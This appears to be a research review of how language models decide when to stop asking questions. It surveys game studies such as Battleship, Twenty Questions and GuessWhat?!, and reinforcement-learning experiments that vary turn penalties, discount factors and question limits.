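Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, studied a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. Four ships are hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. On each turn, a player called the Captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question, which a partner who can see the whole board answers. The Captain has up to 15 questions and 40 shots, and loses if the shots run out while any ship is still afloat. A missed shot only uses up one of the 40, so a shot works like a repeatable guess.

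Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. Three models then played 54 games each as Captain, with GPT-5 answering.

| Captain | Questions asked (of 15) | Questions unused | Shots (of 40) | Ship squares hit | Questions that could reveal nothing new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 6.8 | 28.3 | 97% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 22.8 | 100% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 0.9 | 36.6 | 86% | 14.6% |
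| Llama-4-Scout | 14.9 | 0.1 | 30.4 | 63% | 18.5% |

People and GPT-5 asked several questions early and saved some for later. Llama-4-Scout, a smaller model from Meta, tended to ask all 15 of its questions at the start, before it had hit anything that could suggest a better question. GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout used almost twice as many questions as GPT-5 but did worse.

Their extra questions weren't over-asking in the strict sense, because questions within the limit were free. People earned a bonus of 20 cents per hit and lost 10 cents per miss. Under those rules, leaving seven questions unused could be the mistake. Pairs who asked more also aimed better, with a correlation of 0.68, although better players may simply ask more. Each question did take up both partners' time, which gave people a reason to ask fewer that the bonus didn't reflect.

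The researchers also gave the two weaker models an explicit calculation for choosing between a question and a shot. The program first finds the most informative of several proposed questions. It then asks that question if 0.95 times the average chance of a hit after the answer is higher than the best shot's chance now. If the best shot has a 50% chance now, the question has to raise that to at least 52.6% on average.

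This stopping calculation spread the questions through the game but did not reduce their number. Adding it to a version of GPT-4o that already used calculations to choose its questions and shots raised the number of questions from 11.6 to 15.0 and cut shots from 21.1 to 20.1. That is an improvement if questions carry no penalty, but not if the penalty for a question is more than about 0.3 of the penalty for a shot.

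Choosing better shots mattered much more, because GPT-4o had been getting useful answers and failing to act on them. When the program picked GPT-4o's shots by calculating which square was most likely to hold a ship, the average fell from 36.6 shots to 22.4, even though the model still wrote its own questions and decided when to ask them.

GPT-4o with all the calculations needed nearly three fewer shots than GPT-5 without them, which suggests that GPT-5 could have benefited from asking some of its unused questions. Grand and colleagues didn't run the stopping calculation on GPT-5 because of the expense, so they couldn't test this directly.

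In their second game, a version of Guess Who? with 100 characters, the model had to ask eight questions and then make one guess, so it never decided when to stop. Eight perfect questions can separate 256 characters, but GPT-4o won only 62% of its games and Llama-4-Scout 30%. Choosing the questions and guesses by calculation raised these figures to 90% and 72%. A model can therefore lose often even when it stops at the right time.

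### Stopping before the answer is settled

A model can also stop asking too soon and still guess correctly, which hides the mistake. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters medical questions with some of the patient's information missing, and didn't let it ask for more. It still answered 58% to 69% correctly, compared with 86% to 91% when it had all the information.

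To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, the researchers built problems for which they knew exactly which facts the model needed. Suppose the model knows only that an animal can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. It may need to learn up to three more facts, which are whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. The researchers could then check whether a model had collected enough facts to settle the answer, regardless of what it answered. The models they tested included GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, gpt-oss-20B and several Qwen3 models.

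In logic puzzles, the models almost always recognized that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. They often stopped asking before they had enough information. They could solve the same puzzles when given the missing facts, so the failures came from gathering information, not from the final reasoning.

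Several results suggest that models stop asking too early. The ten-turn limit made little difference to how often models collected enough facts, so they were rarely running out of turns. Models that took more turns did better, and the link grew stronger as more facts were missing. In the logic puzzles, the correlation rose from 0.19 with one missing fact to 0.66 with three. These correlations could reflect differences in the models' general ability, but the researchers also varied the turn limit, and the same model generally did better with more turns in both the logic puzzles and the gene-regulation problems.

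The models also asked for the wrong facts. When they had to name the smallest set of facts that would settle a logic puzzle, no model was right more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling them how many were missing helped only modestly. A bad first question did little harm if the second was good. For 12 of 14 models, the chance of collecting enough facts after a bad question and then a good one was within 5 percentage points of the chance after a good first question.

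The instructions may have encouraged some of the early stopping. In one version of the logic puzzles, the researchers warned the models that the initial facts were insufficient and told them not to guess, but also asked them to find the answer with as few questions as possible. In the math problems, they asked the models to use fewer turns where possible. Questions carried no penalty in either case.

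Huang and colleagues also ran Twenty Questions with a limit of 20 turns, where the evidence points more to poor questions and poor use of the answers. Models narrowed the field well at first, but their later questions often failed to separate the similar candidates that remained. When different models read the same finished conversation and guessed the secret, the stronger ones were right more often, so some games were lost even though the useful questions had already been asked and answered. Mistakes by the simulated answerer don't explain the losses. In a check of 111 games, the guessing model failed in 72%, but only one game contained an identifiable wrong answer.

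### Failing to name the answer

*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) compared models that write out their reasoning before each question with models that don't. Each model played 120 games, with 30 turns in each to name a secret city from the world's 40 most populous. The table shows the harder version, in which the model was given only the conversation so far, without a list of the remaining cities. Identifying one of 40 cities takes 5.32 bits of information.

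| Model | Games won | Average turns | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 8% | 29.6 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 94% | 15.8 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 10% | 29.1 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 93% | 14.9 | 5.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 18.7 | 5.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on language games | 78% | 17.2 | 5.14 |

Reasoning roughly halved the number of turns for both Qwen3 models. The comparison is cleaner for Qwen3-8B, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, while the 30B versions with and without reasoning are separate releases. Reasoning isn't essential, though, since Llama-3.1-8B won most of its games without it.

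Qwen3-8B without reasoning usually collected nearly all the information it needed, but it hardly ever named the right city before the turns ran out. On average, the answers to its questions left only about 1.3 possible cities. This looks like an extreme case of continuing to ask after questions have stopped being useful, but there are two other possible explanations. The model may not have realized how few cities were left, because a separate program kept track of them. The researchers had also told models to avoid questions that reveal the specific target, and a model that took this literally would never have named a city.

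Models did much better when they were shown the list of remaining cities. With the list, Qwen3-8B without reasoning won 77% of its games in an average of 16.0 turns, and every other model won all of its games in 7 to 10 turns. An ideal player would need between 5.3 and 6.3 turns on average. A wrong city only used up a turn, so these games can't show whether any model guessed too soon.

In the two Llama rows, the game-trained model took 17.2 turns per game and the original took 18.7, a difference within the range of chance. Without the original model as a baseline, it could look as if training had taught the model to ask too much.

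### Differences between models and prompts

These studies don't show a general tendency to ask too much or too little. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 asked 17.8 questions about an animal and Gemini-2.5-Flash asked 4.8, while in Battleship GPT-5 left half its questions unused and Llama-4-Scout used nearly all of them. Huang and colleagues found that many models stopped asking too early, but this was in puzzles where the missing facts depended on one another. GPT-4.1 asked both too much and too little within a single study, at least if each animal question carries a penalty of 0.05.

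The effect of the prompt is harder to judge because the wording usually changed along with the game. Dong and colleagues told models to avoid guessing too early in the animal game, but to stop asking in the disease game once they had enough information, which may partly explain GPT-4.1's uneven behavior. Their disease prompt also gave two different limits, 20 questions and 10. In Battleship, Grand and colleagues asked models to find the ships "as efficiently as possible" without saying whether questions counted, and GPT-5 may have saved questions for that reason.

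A turn penalty could therefore improve a model that keeps asking after it has the answer, but worsen one that already stops too soon. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so a training experiment needs its own measurement of when the starting model stops asking, taken with the same prompt and question limit as in training.

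## Training experiments that changed the price of a turn

The clearest way to find out what a turn penalty does is to train the same model several times and change only the penalty. Few of the studies below did exactly this, but each changed some part of the penalty and kept most of the training the same.

### A charge for one optional question

Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, trained a small neural network, called the student, to answer questions about films. The student could look up facts in a film database and, before answering, could ask one question of a program that played the teacher. Each task fixed the kind of question, so the student only had to learn whether to ask it.

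A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. Asking subtracted a cost c, which Li and colleagues set at different values from 0 to 2 to represent the teacher's patience. A student who is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average before any cost, so asking is worthwhile if

2 × (p after asking − p without asking) > c

The top of the range, 2, is also the most a question can be worth, since turning a certain mistake into a certain success raises the score from −1 to +1.

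The researchers trained three kinds of student. A good student had all the relevant facts and received clearly worded questions. A poor student always had a handicap, which depended on the task. A medium student had the handicap half the time. They report the effect of the cost in two tasks:

- In the misspelling task, the teacher's question contained words such as "movvie" and "sttar" that a poor student had never seen. The student could ask whether the teacher meant a particular, correctly spelled question.
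- In the missing-answer task, the database left out every fact that mentioned the correct answer. The student could ask the teacher for the answer, and had to remember it through some unrelated conversation until the teacher repeated the question.

When the penalty for asking was small, poor students always asked. As the penalty grew, they asked less and became less accurate. Medium students also became less accurate, but good students lost little accuracy by not asking. Good students never needed to ask in the misspelling task, because they already understood the question. In the missing-answer task they asked only when the penalty was small, and they stopped asking at a smaller penalty than medium and poor students.

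The inequality explains the order in which the students stopped asking. A good student who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 0.2 points from asking, even if the reply is perfect, while a poor student can gain far more. In separate experiments with no penalty for asking, networks that had to answer the missing-answer task without asking got less than 1% right, and networks that could ask got 89% right, so asking added about 1.75 points on average. In the misspelling task, accuracy was 74% without asking and 81% when networks could ask, a gain of only about 0.13 points. These networks handled unfamiliar words better than those in the experiment that penalized questions, so the two gains are only a rough guide to the penalty at which a poor student should have stopped asking.

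The value of asking also depends on how well the student uses the reply. Li and colleagues got better results when they trained the student to answer for eight passes through the data before training it to decide whether to ask. A student that learned both at once would have been judging the value of questions before it could use the replies well.

The experiments without a turn penalty also showed a drawback to training with questions always available. In one task, the student could ask the teacher to rephrase a misspelled question. When tested without this option, networks trained only on dialogues with such requests got 64% right, while networks trained on dialogues without them got 75% right. A model trained to ask questions without penalty may therefore do worse than one trained without questions if it later has to answer unaided.

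The penalty experiment is still good evidence that penalizing questions can change how often a trained model asks, and that the change depends on how useful the question is. But because results varied a lot between training runs, the researchers ran each task five times and kept the best model. The curves therefore show what training at each penalty can achieve, and a typical run may do worse. Also, the student could ask only one question, so it never had to decide whether to ask another.

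### Discount factors in a number game

Liu and colleagues used the discount factor to vary how much each extra turn reduced the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model from Alibaba, to find a hidden number between 1 and 50. The model guesses a number on each turn and learns whether the hidden number is larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, guessing the middle of the remaining range each time.

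Lower discount factors shortened games toward the optimal number of turns, which Liu and colleagues give as log₂ 50, or about 5.6, the number of bits needed to identify one of 50 numbers. The true optimum is slightly lower, because a guess can be right before the range is narrowed to one number. A perfect binary search takes 4.86 guesses on average and never more than 6. Counting up from 1 would take 25.5 on average.

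A very mild discount makes fast wins worth barely more than slow ones. If a win earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a discount factor of 0.9 makes a win on turn 5 worth 0.66 at the start of the game and a win on turn 10 worth 0.39. With a discount factor of 0.999, the values are 0.996 and 0.991.

Liu and colleagues used a variant of REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes each turn more or less likely according to the return that followed it. Like GRPO, their variant divides by a standard deviation, so it can enlarge a small difference between returns when the model wins every game in a batch. If the batch also contains losses, a difference of 0.005 between two wins stays small.

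The experiment shows that discounting can teach a model to search efficiently, but not that it teaches a model when to stop asking. Every turn in this game is a guess, and the game continues after a wrong one. The model never has to choose between asking another question and committing to an answer, so the only way to finish sooner is to make more informative guesses. In Twenty Questions with a final guess, a model could also shorten its games by guessing too soon.

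### Why whole-game GRPO has no discount

Whole-game GRPO, as noted earlier, effectively fixes γ at 1. Liu and colleagues trace this to what the algorithm counts as one action.

GRPO scores an action by comparing it with other attempts from the same starting point. This is easy with a math problem, because the model can write 16 answers to the same question. In a game, a fair comparison at turn 7 would need several continuations from the same first six turns, and each of the other turns would need its own set. With four continuations from each turn, a five-turn game would branch into 1,024 games and a twenty-turn game into about a trillion.

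To avoid this, researchers usually treat everything the model writes in a game as one long action. The algorithm then only needs several complete games with the same secret. But a discount factor has no effect in this setup, because it reduces rewards that arrive after later actions, and each game has only one action.

A designer could still multiply the reward for a win by 0.98 for each turn before the algorithm compares the games. But every turn in a game would get the same credit, so training would make a wasted question in a quick win more likely, along with the good questions.

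According to Liu and colleagues, other researchers who use GRPO have instead adjusted the maximum number of turns until the model behaved efficiently.

### Rewarding progress while charging for turns

Auzina and colleagues scored each turn of Twenty Questions separately instead of treating the whole game as one long action. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and a larger Qwen3 model answered the questions. The secret words were common English nouns, 1,000 for training and more than 400 others for testing.

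The reward for a turn had four parts:

- Winning the game earned 2.00. The researchers carried this outcome back to the earlier turns.
- Each turn lost 0.05.
- A repeated question lost another 1.00, and an invalid one lost 5.00.
- A question earned a bonus if its answer made the model think the correct secret was more likely.

To calculate the bonus, the software takes the probability b that the model itself would complete the phrase "Is the secret" with the right word. It compares the probability after turn t with the probability one turn earlier:

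bonus = 0.1 × max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0)

Calculating the bonus requires knowing the secret, which the software does during training. Before training with the bonus, the researchers tested whether it picked out good questions. They had a model propose eight questions per turn and always asked the one whose answer most raised the probability of the secret. The model won substantially more games this way.

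With the bonus, asking a question can raise the reward despite the turn penalty. An answer that doubles the probability of the secret adds about 0.07, more than the 0.05 penalty for the turn. For a player with accurate probabilities and correct answers, the average bonus is 0.069 points per bit of expected information gain, so a question must have an expected gain of 0.72 bits to offset the penalty. A question that splits the possibilities evenly gains one bit and raises the reward slightly, while one that splits them 90 to 10 gains only 0.47 bits and lowers it.

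Real models' probabilities are less orderly. Auzina and colleagues report that the change in log probability on a single turn ranged from about −22 to 24. Multiplied by 0.1, the largest increase gives a bonus of about 2.4, which is more than the reward for a win. Because the formula has no penalty for a fall in probability, a model could also earn a bonus for regaining confidence it had just lost.

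Before this training, both models learned to imitate games won by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each secret, the researchers chose the win with the fewest turns, so the models had seen efficient play before any turn penalty applied. The table compares the models at each stage with a version trained by whole-game GRPO, which the paper calls StarPO. The last column gives the share of secrets that a model found at least once in eight attempts.

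| Model | Training | Games won | Found in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Imitation only | 10.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Imitation, then whole-game GRPO | 16.5% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Imitation, then turn-by-turn rewards with the bonus | 24.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 5.0% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation only | 13.3% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation, then whole-game GRPO | 24.4% | 59.1% |
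| Qwen3-4B | Imitation, then turn-by-turn rewards with the bonus | 33.7% | 64.0% |

Another table in the paper gives 35.7% for the last model, but the order of the methods is the same. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion parameters, won 14.4% of its games. Some of the trained models' wins came from questions that named several candidates at once.

The average number of questions per game and the share of repeated questions fell during training under both methods, but they fell faster with the bonus. The turn penalty can't explain that difference, because the whole-game version had the same 0.05 penalty. The researchers changed two other things together, the bonus and the turn-by-turn comparison of attempts.

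### What the turn penalty contributed

The researchers tested the turn penalty more directly in an ablation, which leaves out parts of a method to see what each contributes. Success on the training words was highest with all the parts of the reward in place. Among the parts meant to stabilize training, the 0.05 turn penalty had the largest effect.

The turn penalty could have helped the models win by discouraging wasted questions, instead of only trading success for speed. A model that wastes questions often loses when the limit is 20 turns, and these models started out winning only about one game in ten. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because it compared success rates and not the number of turns. It also measured success only on the words that the models had trained on.

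It is also unclear how the penalty could have had any effect. The algorithm applies GRPO's comparison to each turn separately, across 16 games with the same secret. If all 16 games are still running on turn 7, they all lose 0.05 on that turn, and subtracting the average removes the penalty. For example, rewards of 0.07, 0.02 and 0 lead to the same training as 0.02, −0.03 and −0.05.

The penalty can still affect the advantages if the comparison includes games that have already ended. Suppose four of the 16 games finished before turn 7 and the software records a reward of 0 for each on that turn. If nothing else differs, the 12 unfinished games each get an advantage of −0.58, and training makes every question the model asked on turn 7 of those games less likely. That would discourage long games, but it wouldn't distinguish useful questions on that turn from useless ones.

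It can also persist if the software adds up the penalty for the whole game and applies the total to every turn, as it does with the outcome. Each turn would then receive 2.00 − 0.25, or 1.75, in a five-turn win and 1.00 in a twenty-turn win. This would favor quick wins from the first question on.

Auzina and colleagues describe the turn penalty both as a constant penalty on each turn and as a penalty on the number of turns, and they don't specify how finished games enter the comparison. The ablation is evidence that the penalty helped in their setup, but it isn't clear what incentive the models received. Anyone who copies the formula and drops finished games from the comparison could have a turn penalty that does nothing. Whole-game GRPO doesn't have this problem, because a longer game has a larger total penalty.

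The researchers also varied the size of the bonus, which changes how much of the turn penalty a good question offsets. A multiplier of 0.1 worked best on validation words. At 0.05, even a perfect halving question adds only about 0.035, less than the 0.05 turn penalty, so every typical question reduced the reward. Training still remained stable, and models could learn. At 0.5 and above, the same question adds at least 0.35, which is large compared with the reward for winning, and training collapsed.

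### Longer games and new tasks

Auzina and colleagues then let the trained models play for up to 50 turns, though training games had lasted at most 20. Success continued to rise. At 50 turns, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus had a win rate 26 percentage points higher than the one trained with whole-game GRPO, up from a 9-point gap at 20 turns.

The turn penalty therefore hadn't made the model give up once a game ran long. But at the penalty rate used in training, going from turn 20 to turn 50 would subtract another 1.50 from the reward, three-quarters of the value of a win. The model would need to win more than three-quarters of the games that ran to turn 50 for the extra turns to increase its reward. The test measured only success, so it shows how many secrets the model could find with more questions, but not how many questions it should have asked.

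The models also did better than the whole-game version in four tasks that they hadn't trained on:

| Task | Turn limit | Gain with 1.7 billion parameters | Gain with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's home city | 20 | 3.6 points | 12.6 points |
| Solve a murder mystery | 20 | 24.5 points | 28.5 points |
| Find the cause of a customer's problem | 20 | 5.1 points | 11.1 points |

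These gains are measured in percentage points of first-attempt success. In the fourth task, the model could have a three-turn conversation with a simulated user before giving personal advice, and its scores improved by up to 15%.

In one example from the city game, the secret was Ujjain, an Indian city known for its temples. The model trained with the bonus asked early about religious and cultural importance and won in 9 turns. The whole-game version went through Indian states one after another and needed 16.

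The customer-service example is less convincing because the simulated customer kept contradicting itself. The customer's car was vibrating because of a worn engine mount. The model trained with the bonus found the cause in 10 turns, while the whole-game version used all 20 and asked mostly about the make of the car. The make was irrelevant, but the customer called the car a Honda, then a Toyota Corolla, then a Honda again, which gave the model little chance to settle the matter and move on.

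In Twenty Questions, the results didn't depend on which program answered the questions. With two much larger models answering, the 4-billion-parameter model won 31.2% and 37.6% of its games, compared with 17.5% and 16.5% for the version trained only by imitation. These tests support the training method as a whole but provide little evidence about the turn penalty, since both methods included it and the researchers didn't repeat the tests without it.

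### A price sweep in health conversations

*Ask or Answer* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for several turn penalties, which none of the game experiments above does. It studies a different kind of conversation, in which a language model tries to correct a false health claim. On each turn, the model either asks the user a clarifying question or gives its correction. GPT-4o-mini played the users, who differed in how well they understood health information and how firmly they believed the claim. Another language model scored how well the correction suited the user, from 0 to 1.

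The penalty for asking another question rises as the conversation goes on. A model that has asked n questions should ask another only if the expected improvement in final quality exceeds c × n. After three questions, that threshold is 0.03 if c is 0.01 and 0.15 if c is 0.05.

| Value of c | Average turns | Quality of the correction | Responses with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.83 | 0.51 | 11% |
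| 0.01 | 3.56 | 0.72 | 6% |
| 0.03 | 3.00 | 0.71 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.71 | 9% |

Introducing a small turn penalty had a much larger effect than raising it. The model trained without a penalty used the most turns and gave the worst corrections. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.01 removed more than two turns and improved quality by 0.21, whereas raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 removed about half a turn and hardly changed quality. The model averaged exactly 3.00 turns at the two higher penalties, which suggests that it had learned to stop after about three turns with almost every user, whatever they needed.

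Leaving questions unpenalized can't hurt an ideal player, but it hurt this model, possibly because of how Song and colleagues estimated the value of asking. They trained the model on stored conversations. For each point in a conversation, they scored an immediate correction by its own quality, but scored a question by the best result that any of the stored continuations reached. The best of several continuations is usually better than a typical one, so this method overestimates the value of asking. A penalty on questions offsets some of that error. The penalty that worked best in this experiment may therefore partly reflect the error, and it can't be read as a measure of how much questions bother users.

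A second comparison supports the earlier point about looking only one step ahead. When the researchers rewarded a question only for what it gained on the next turn, the model stopped after 2.00 turns on average and quality fell to 0.60. With c at 0.01 and a reward based on the end of the conversation, it averaged 3.56 turns and quality was 0.72. A turn penalty that works well when the reward counts later benefits could make a model stop too soon when the reward ignores them.

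### Price and the penalty for being wrong

None of these four studies varied both the penalty for asking a question and the penalty for a wrong guess. Li and colleagues always subtracted 1 point for a wrong answer. In the number game and Twenty Questions, a wrong guess only used up a turn. The health conversations had no single right answer to guess.

The turn penalty and the penalty for a wrong answer should interact, as they do for an ideal player in the eight-secret game. If a correct answer scores 1, a question that raises accuracy from 60% to 90% adds 0.3 points to the expected score when a wrong answer scores 0, and 0.6 when a wrong answer loses 1. With a turn penalty of 0.5, the model should therefore answer immediately in the first case and ask in the second.

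Training the same model on several combinations of price and penalty would show whether it learns this trade-off. If only the price changes, a drop in questions is harder to interpret, because the model may have dropped just the questions that were no longer worthwhile, or it may be asking less often about everything. The 2016 results help a little, since students with more to gain kept asking at higher prices. However, the good and poor students were separate networks, each trained on its own kind of problem, so only the medium student had to judge on each problem whether it needed help.

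The studies also don't show how much the form of the penalty matters. None of them compared a plain turn penalty with a success-gated one of the same size, even though only the plain penalty gives a model a reason to finish quickly when it is about to lose.

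## Training experiments that changed the number of questions allowed

Unlike a turn penalty, a question limit does not lower the model's reward for asking questions within the limit. When the model reaches a *hard limit*, the software ends the game or forces a guess. The model can keep asking questions past a *soft limit*, but it loses some or all of its reward.

A model can learn a fixed question limit by playing. If the limit varies from game to game, the model can't plan for it unless the software states it. In their 50-turn test, Auzina and colleagues changed the limit only after training, whereas the experiments below made the limit part of training.

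### Eight questions in GuessWhat?!

In *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, three small neural networks play GuessWhat?!, a game of finding a hidden object in a picture. The asker writes at most 8 questions, the answerer replies to them, and the guesser reads the finished conversation and guesses the object. The asker can end the conversation sooner by producing a stop marker.

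The reward depends only on success. The asker first learned to imitate people from about 155,000 human games, which averaged 5.3 questions each. Training on the reward then raised its score on new pictures from 45.0% to 62.0%, on a scale where 100% is the human success rate (84.4% of games).

The trained asker stopped after 4.1 questions on average, even though questions carried no penalty. An ideal player would keep asking as long as another answer might help. But in this experiment the answerer was wrong 21.5% of the time, and the guesser picked the wrong object in 36.2% of its test games. The researchers suggest that extra questions confused the guesser and so lowered the chance of winning, which would give the asker a reason to stop even without a penalty.

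The asker also stopped too early in some games, especially when the picture contained many objects of the same kind.

Whether the asker stopped also depended on how the software chose its words. One method, beam search, looks for the most likely sequence of words and compares sequences by their average probability per word. Almost every question in this game starts with "is it", which is easy to predict, so starting another question nearly always scored better than stopping. In one game, the asker trained only to imitate people asked four times in a row whether the object was a ball. When the software instead drew each word at random according to its probability, the conversations did end. A model that always uses up its limit may therefore do so because of how it generates text, and changing the reward wouldn't necessarily fix that.

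### A bonus for finishing early

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Asking the Difficult Questions*, gave the GuessWhat?! asker a reason to hurry. If the limit is J_max and the asker wins after J questions, the reward is

1 + λ × J_max / J

and a loss earns 0. The number λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ at 0.1 and a limit of 8, for example, a win earns 1.80 after one question, 1.40 after two, 1.20 after four and 1.10 after eight. The second question lowers the prize by 0.40 and the eighth by only 0.014.

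The incentive to stop is therefore strongest at the beginning, before the asker has learned much. Under these figures, an asker who is 80% sure after one question should guess immediately, because that guess has an expected reward of 1.44, while a certain win one question later earns only 1.40.

Because the limit is part of the formula, changing it also changes how much each question lowers the prize. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 with the same λ would double the bonus, and the second question would then lower the prize by 0.80. An experiment that compared the two limits couldn't separate the effect of allowing more questions from the effect of a larger penalty per question.

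Two other rewards apply to individual questions. The progressive reward is the change in the guesser's probability for the right object after each answer. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the total doesn't depend on how many questions the asker used. The asker can't gain reward by lowering the probability and then raising it again, as it could under the bonus that Auzina and colleagues used. The informativeness reward discourages questions that would get the same answer for every object in the picture. The researchers report that their asker did much better than the one rewarded only for winning.

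### A preset number of questions

Many GuessWhat?! systems never decide when to stop asking questions. Pang and Wang (2020) explain in *Guessing State Tracking for Visual Dialogue* that most guessers make one guess after a preset number of questions. Their own experiments used 5 or 8 questions, as did several earlier studies.

A preset number of questions makes systems easy to compare, because each guesser gets the same number of answers. But no single number suits every picture. If every answer is correct and each question rules out half the remaining objects, a picture with four objects needs two questions, so a system that always asks five asks three more than it needs. A crowded picture may need more than five, particularly if some answers are wrong. Some researchers have therefore trained models to choose when to guess.

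Pang and Wang kept the preset number of questions but had the guesser update its probability for every object after each answer. Training encouraged the guesser to give the right object a high probability early and not lower it afterward. The new guesser beat earlier ones with both 5 and 8 questions. Paired with a strong asker, it correctly identified 83.3% of newly chosen objects in pictures from the training set, close to human players' 84.4%.

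A running probability could also be used to decide when to stop, for example by guessing once one object reaches 90%. But a better guesser could make games longer, because once further questions no longer mislead it, a success-only reward does not favor stopping before the limit.

### A household robot with free questions

*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a soft limit. A simulated robot is told, for example, to bring "the cup" in a home with several cups. It has to explore and then ask yes-or-no questions about color, size or location to find out which one the user wants.

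In each task, K is the minimum number of questions needed to identify the object. The researchers trained separate versions of the robot that could ask B questions without a specific penalty, with B set to K, K + 1, K + 2 or K + 4. As B increased, the robot completed more tasks but also asked more questions relative to the minimum. One likely reason it completed more tasks is that K assumes perfectly chosen questions, so a robot limited to K can't recover from a poor question without exceeding the limit.

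By default, B equaled K. In the main results, the robot completed 45.9% of tasks of familiar kinds in new homes and asked 0.9 times the minimum number of questions. When tasks required telling apart more objects than in training, it completed 38.7% and asked 1.5 times the minimum.

Completing the task earned 10 points, while each question beyond the limit B lost only 0.05 points and every step lost 0.01. By those figures alone, an extra question was worth asking if it raised the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. The discount factor of 0.99 probably mattered more than the penalty for extra questions. Each step of delay, including steps spent on questions within the limit, reduced the value of a later success by 1%, or up to 0.1 points.

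The researchers penalized the robot's unnecessary questions much more heavily in evaluation than in training. One of their measures divides the credit for a completed task by 1 plus the number of missing or unnecessary questions. A single unnecessary question halves that score, but in training it reduced the reward for success by only about 1% or 2%.

The robot also wasn't told its limit. Its inputs were the instruction, what it had seen and done, and the user's replies. It had to work out K, which it could do only after finding all the objects that matched the instruction.

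A robot that earned 10 points for success and nothing else never completed a task or asked a question. The GuessWhat?! asker could learn from a reward given only for winning because it had first imitated people and already won some of its games.

### Four ways to treat overspending

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven training objectives under limits that changed from task to task. In AppWorld, the model writes short programs to operate simulated apps. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid and handles objects. None of the tasks involved asking questions, so the results apply to question-asking only by analogy.

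The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In AppWorld they limited the number of steps, calls to the apps, or *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In BabyAI they limited turns. One of the eleven objectives ignored the limit and rewarded only success. The table shows the rewards the other ten would give under a limit of 20 turns, with the researchers' name for each objective in parentheses.

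| Rule | Success on turn 10 | Success on turn 20 | Success on turn 30 | Failure on turn 20 | Failure on turn 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off at the limit (Trunc) | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| Zero reward for overspending (Gate) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative reward for overspending (Gate-Neg) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Gradual penalty beyond the limit, straight line (Linear-Mag) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
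| Gradual penalty beyond the limit, curve (Sigmoid-Gate) | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Gradual reduction of successes only (Exp-Mag) | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty from the first turn, straight line (Linear-Cost) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| Penalty from the first turn, curve (Sigmoid) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.50 | −0.73 |
| Adjustable penalty for any overspending (Rate) | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 to 0 |
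| Adjustable penalty plus a gradual one (Dual) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 to −0.25 |

A cut-off ends the attempt at the limit, and the model keeps whatever it achieved by then. Under the zero-reward rule, the attempt continues, but a late success is worth no more than a failure. The negative-reward rule scores a late success below a failure that stayed within the limit.

The gradual penalties leave turns up to the limit free and reduce the reward for going over it. The straight-line version subtracts 0.025 for each turn beyond 20, up to a total of 0.5, so a success on turn 40 or later would still earn 0.5. The curved version subtracts about twice as much for the first extra turn, and its total penalty approaches 1.

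The software sets the adjustable penalties by tracking how often the model exceeds each limit. It raises the penalty for a limit that the model exceeds too often and lowers it otherwise. Lamb and colleagues capped these penalties so that a late success never scores below a failure within the limit.

Training used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the size of a penalty still matters when every attempt in a group succeeds.

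### Success within the limit and staying within it

The researchers measured how often a model succeeded at a task within the limit, and how often it finished within the limit whether or not it succeeded. They call the second measure compliance. The table reports only success within the limit. Its last column gives each rule's gap from the best rule at each limit, in percentage points, averaged across limits.

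| Rule | How often it did best | Average gap to the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable penalty plus a gradual one | 10.8% | 2.92 |
| Zero reward for overspending | 12.4% | 3.33 |
| Penalty from the first turn, straight line | 11.6% | 3.75 |
| Gradual penalty beyond the limit, curve | 20.1% | 3.82 |
| Penalty from the first turn, curve | 14.0% | 4.31 |
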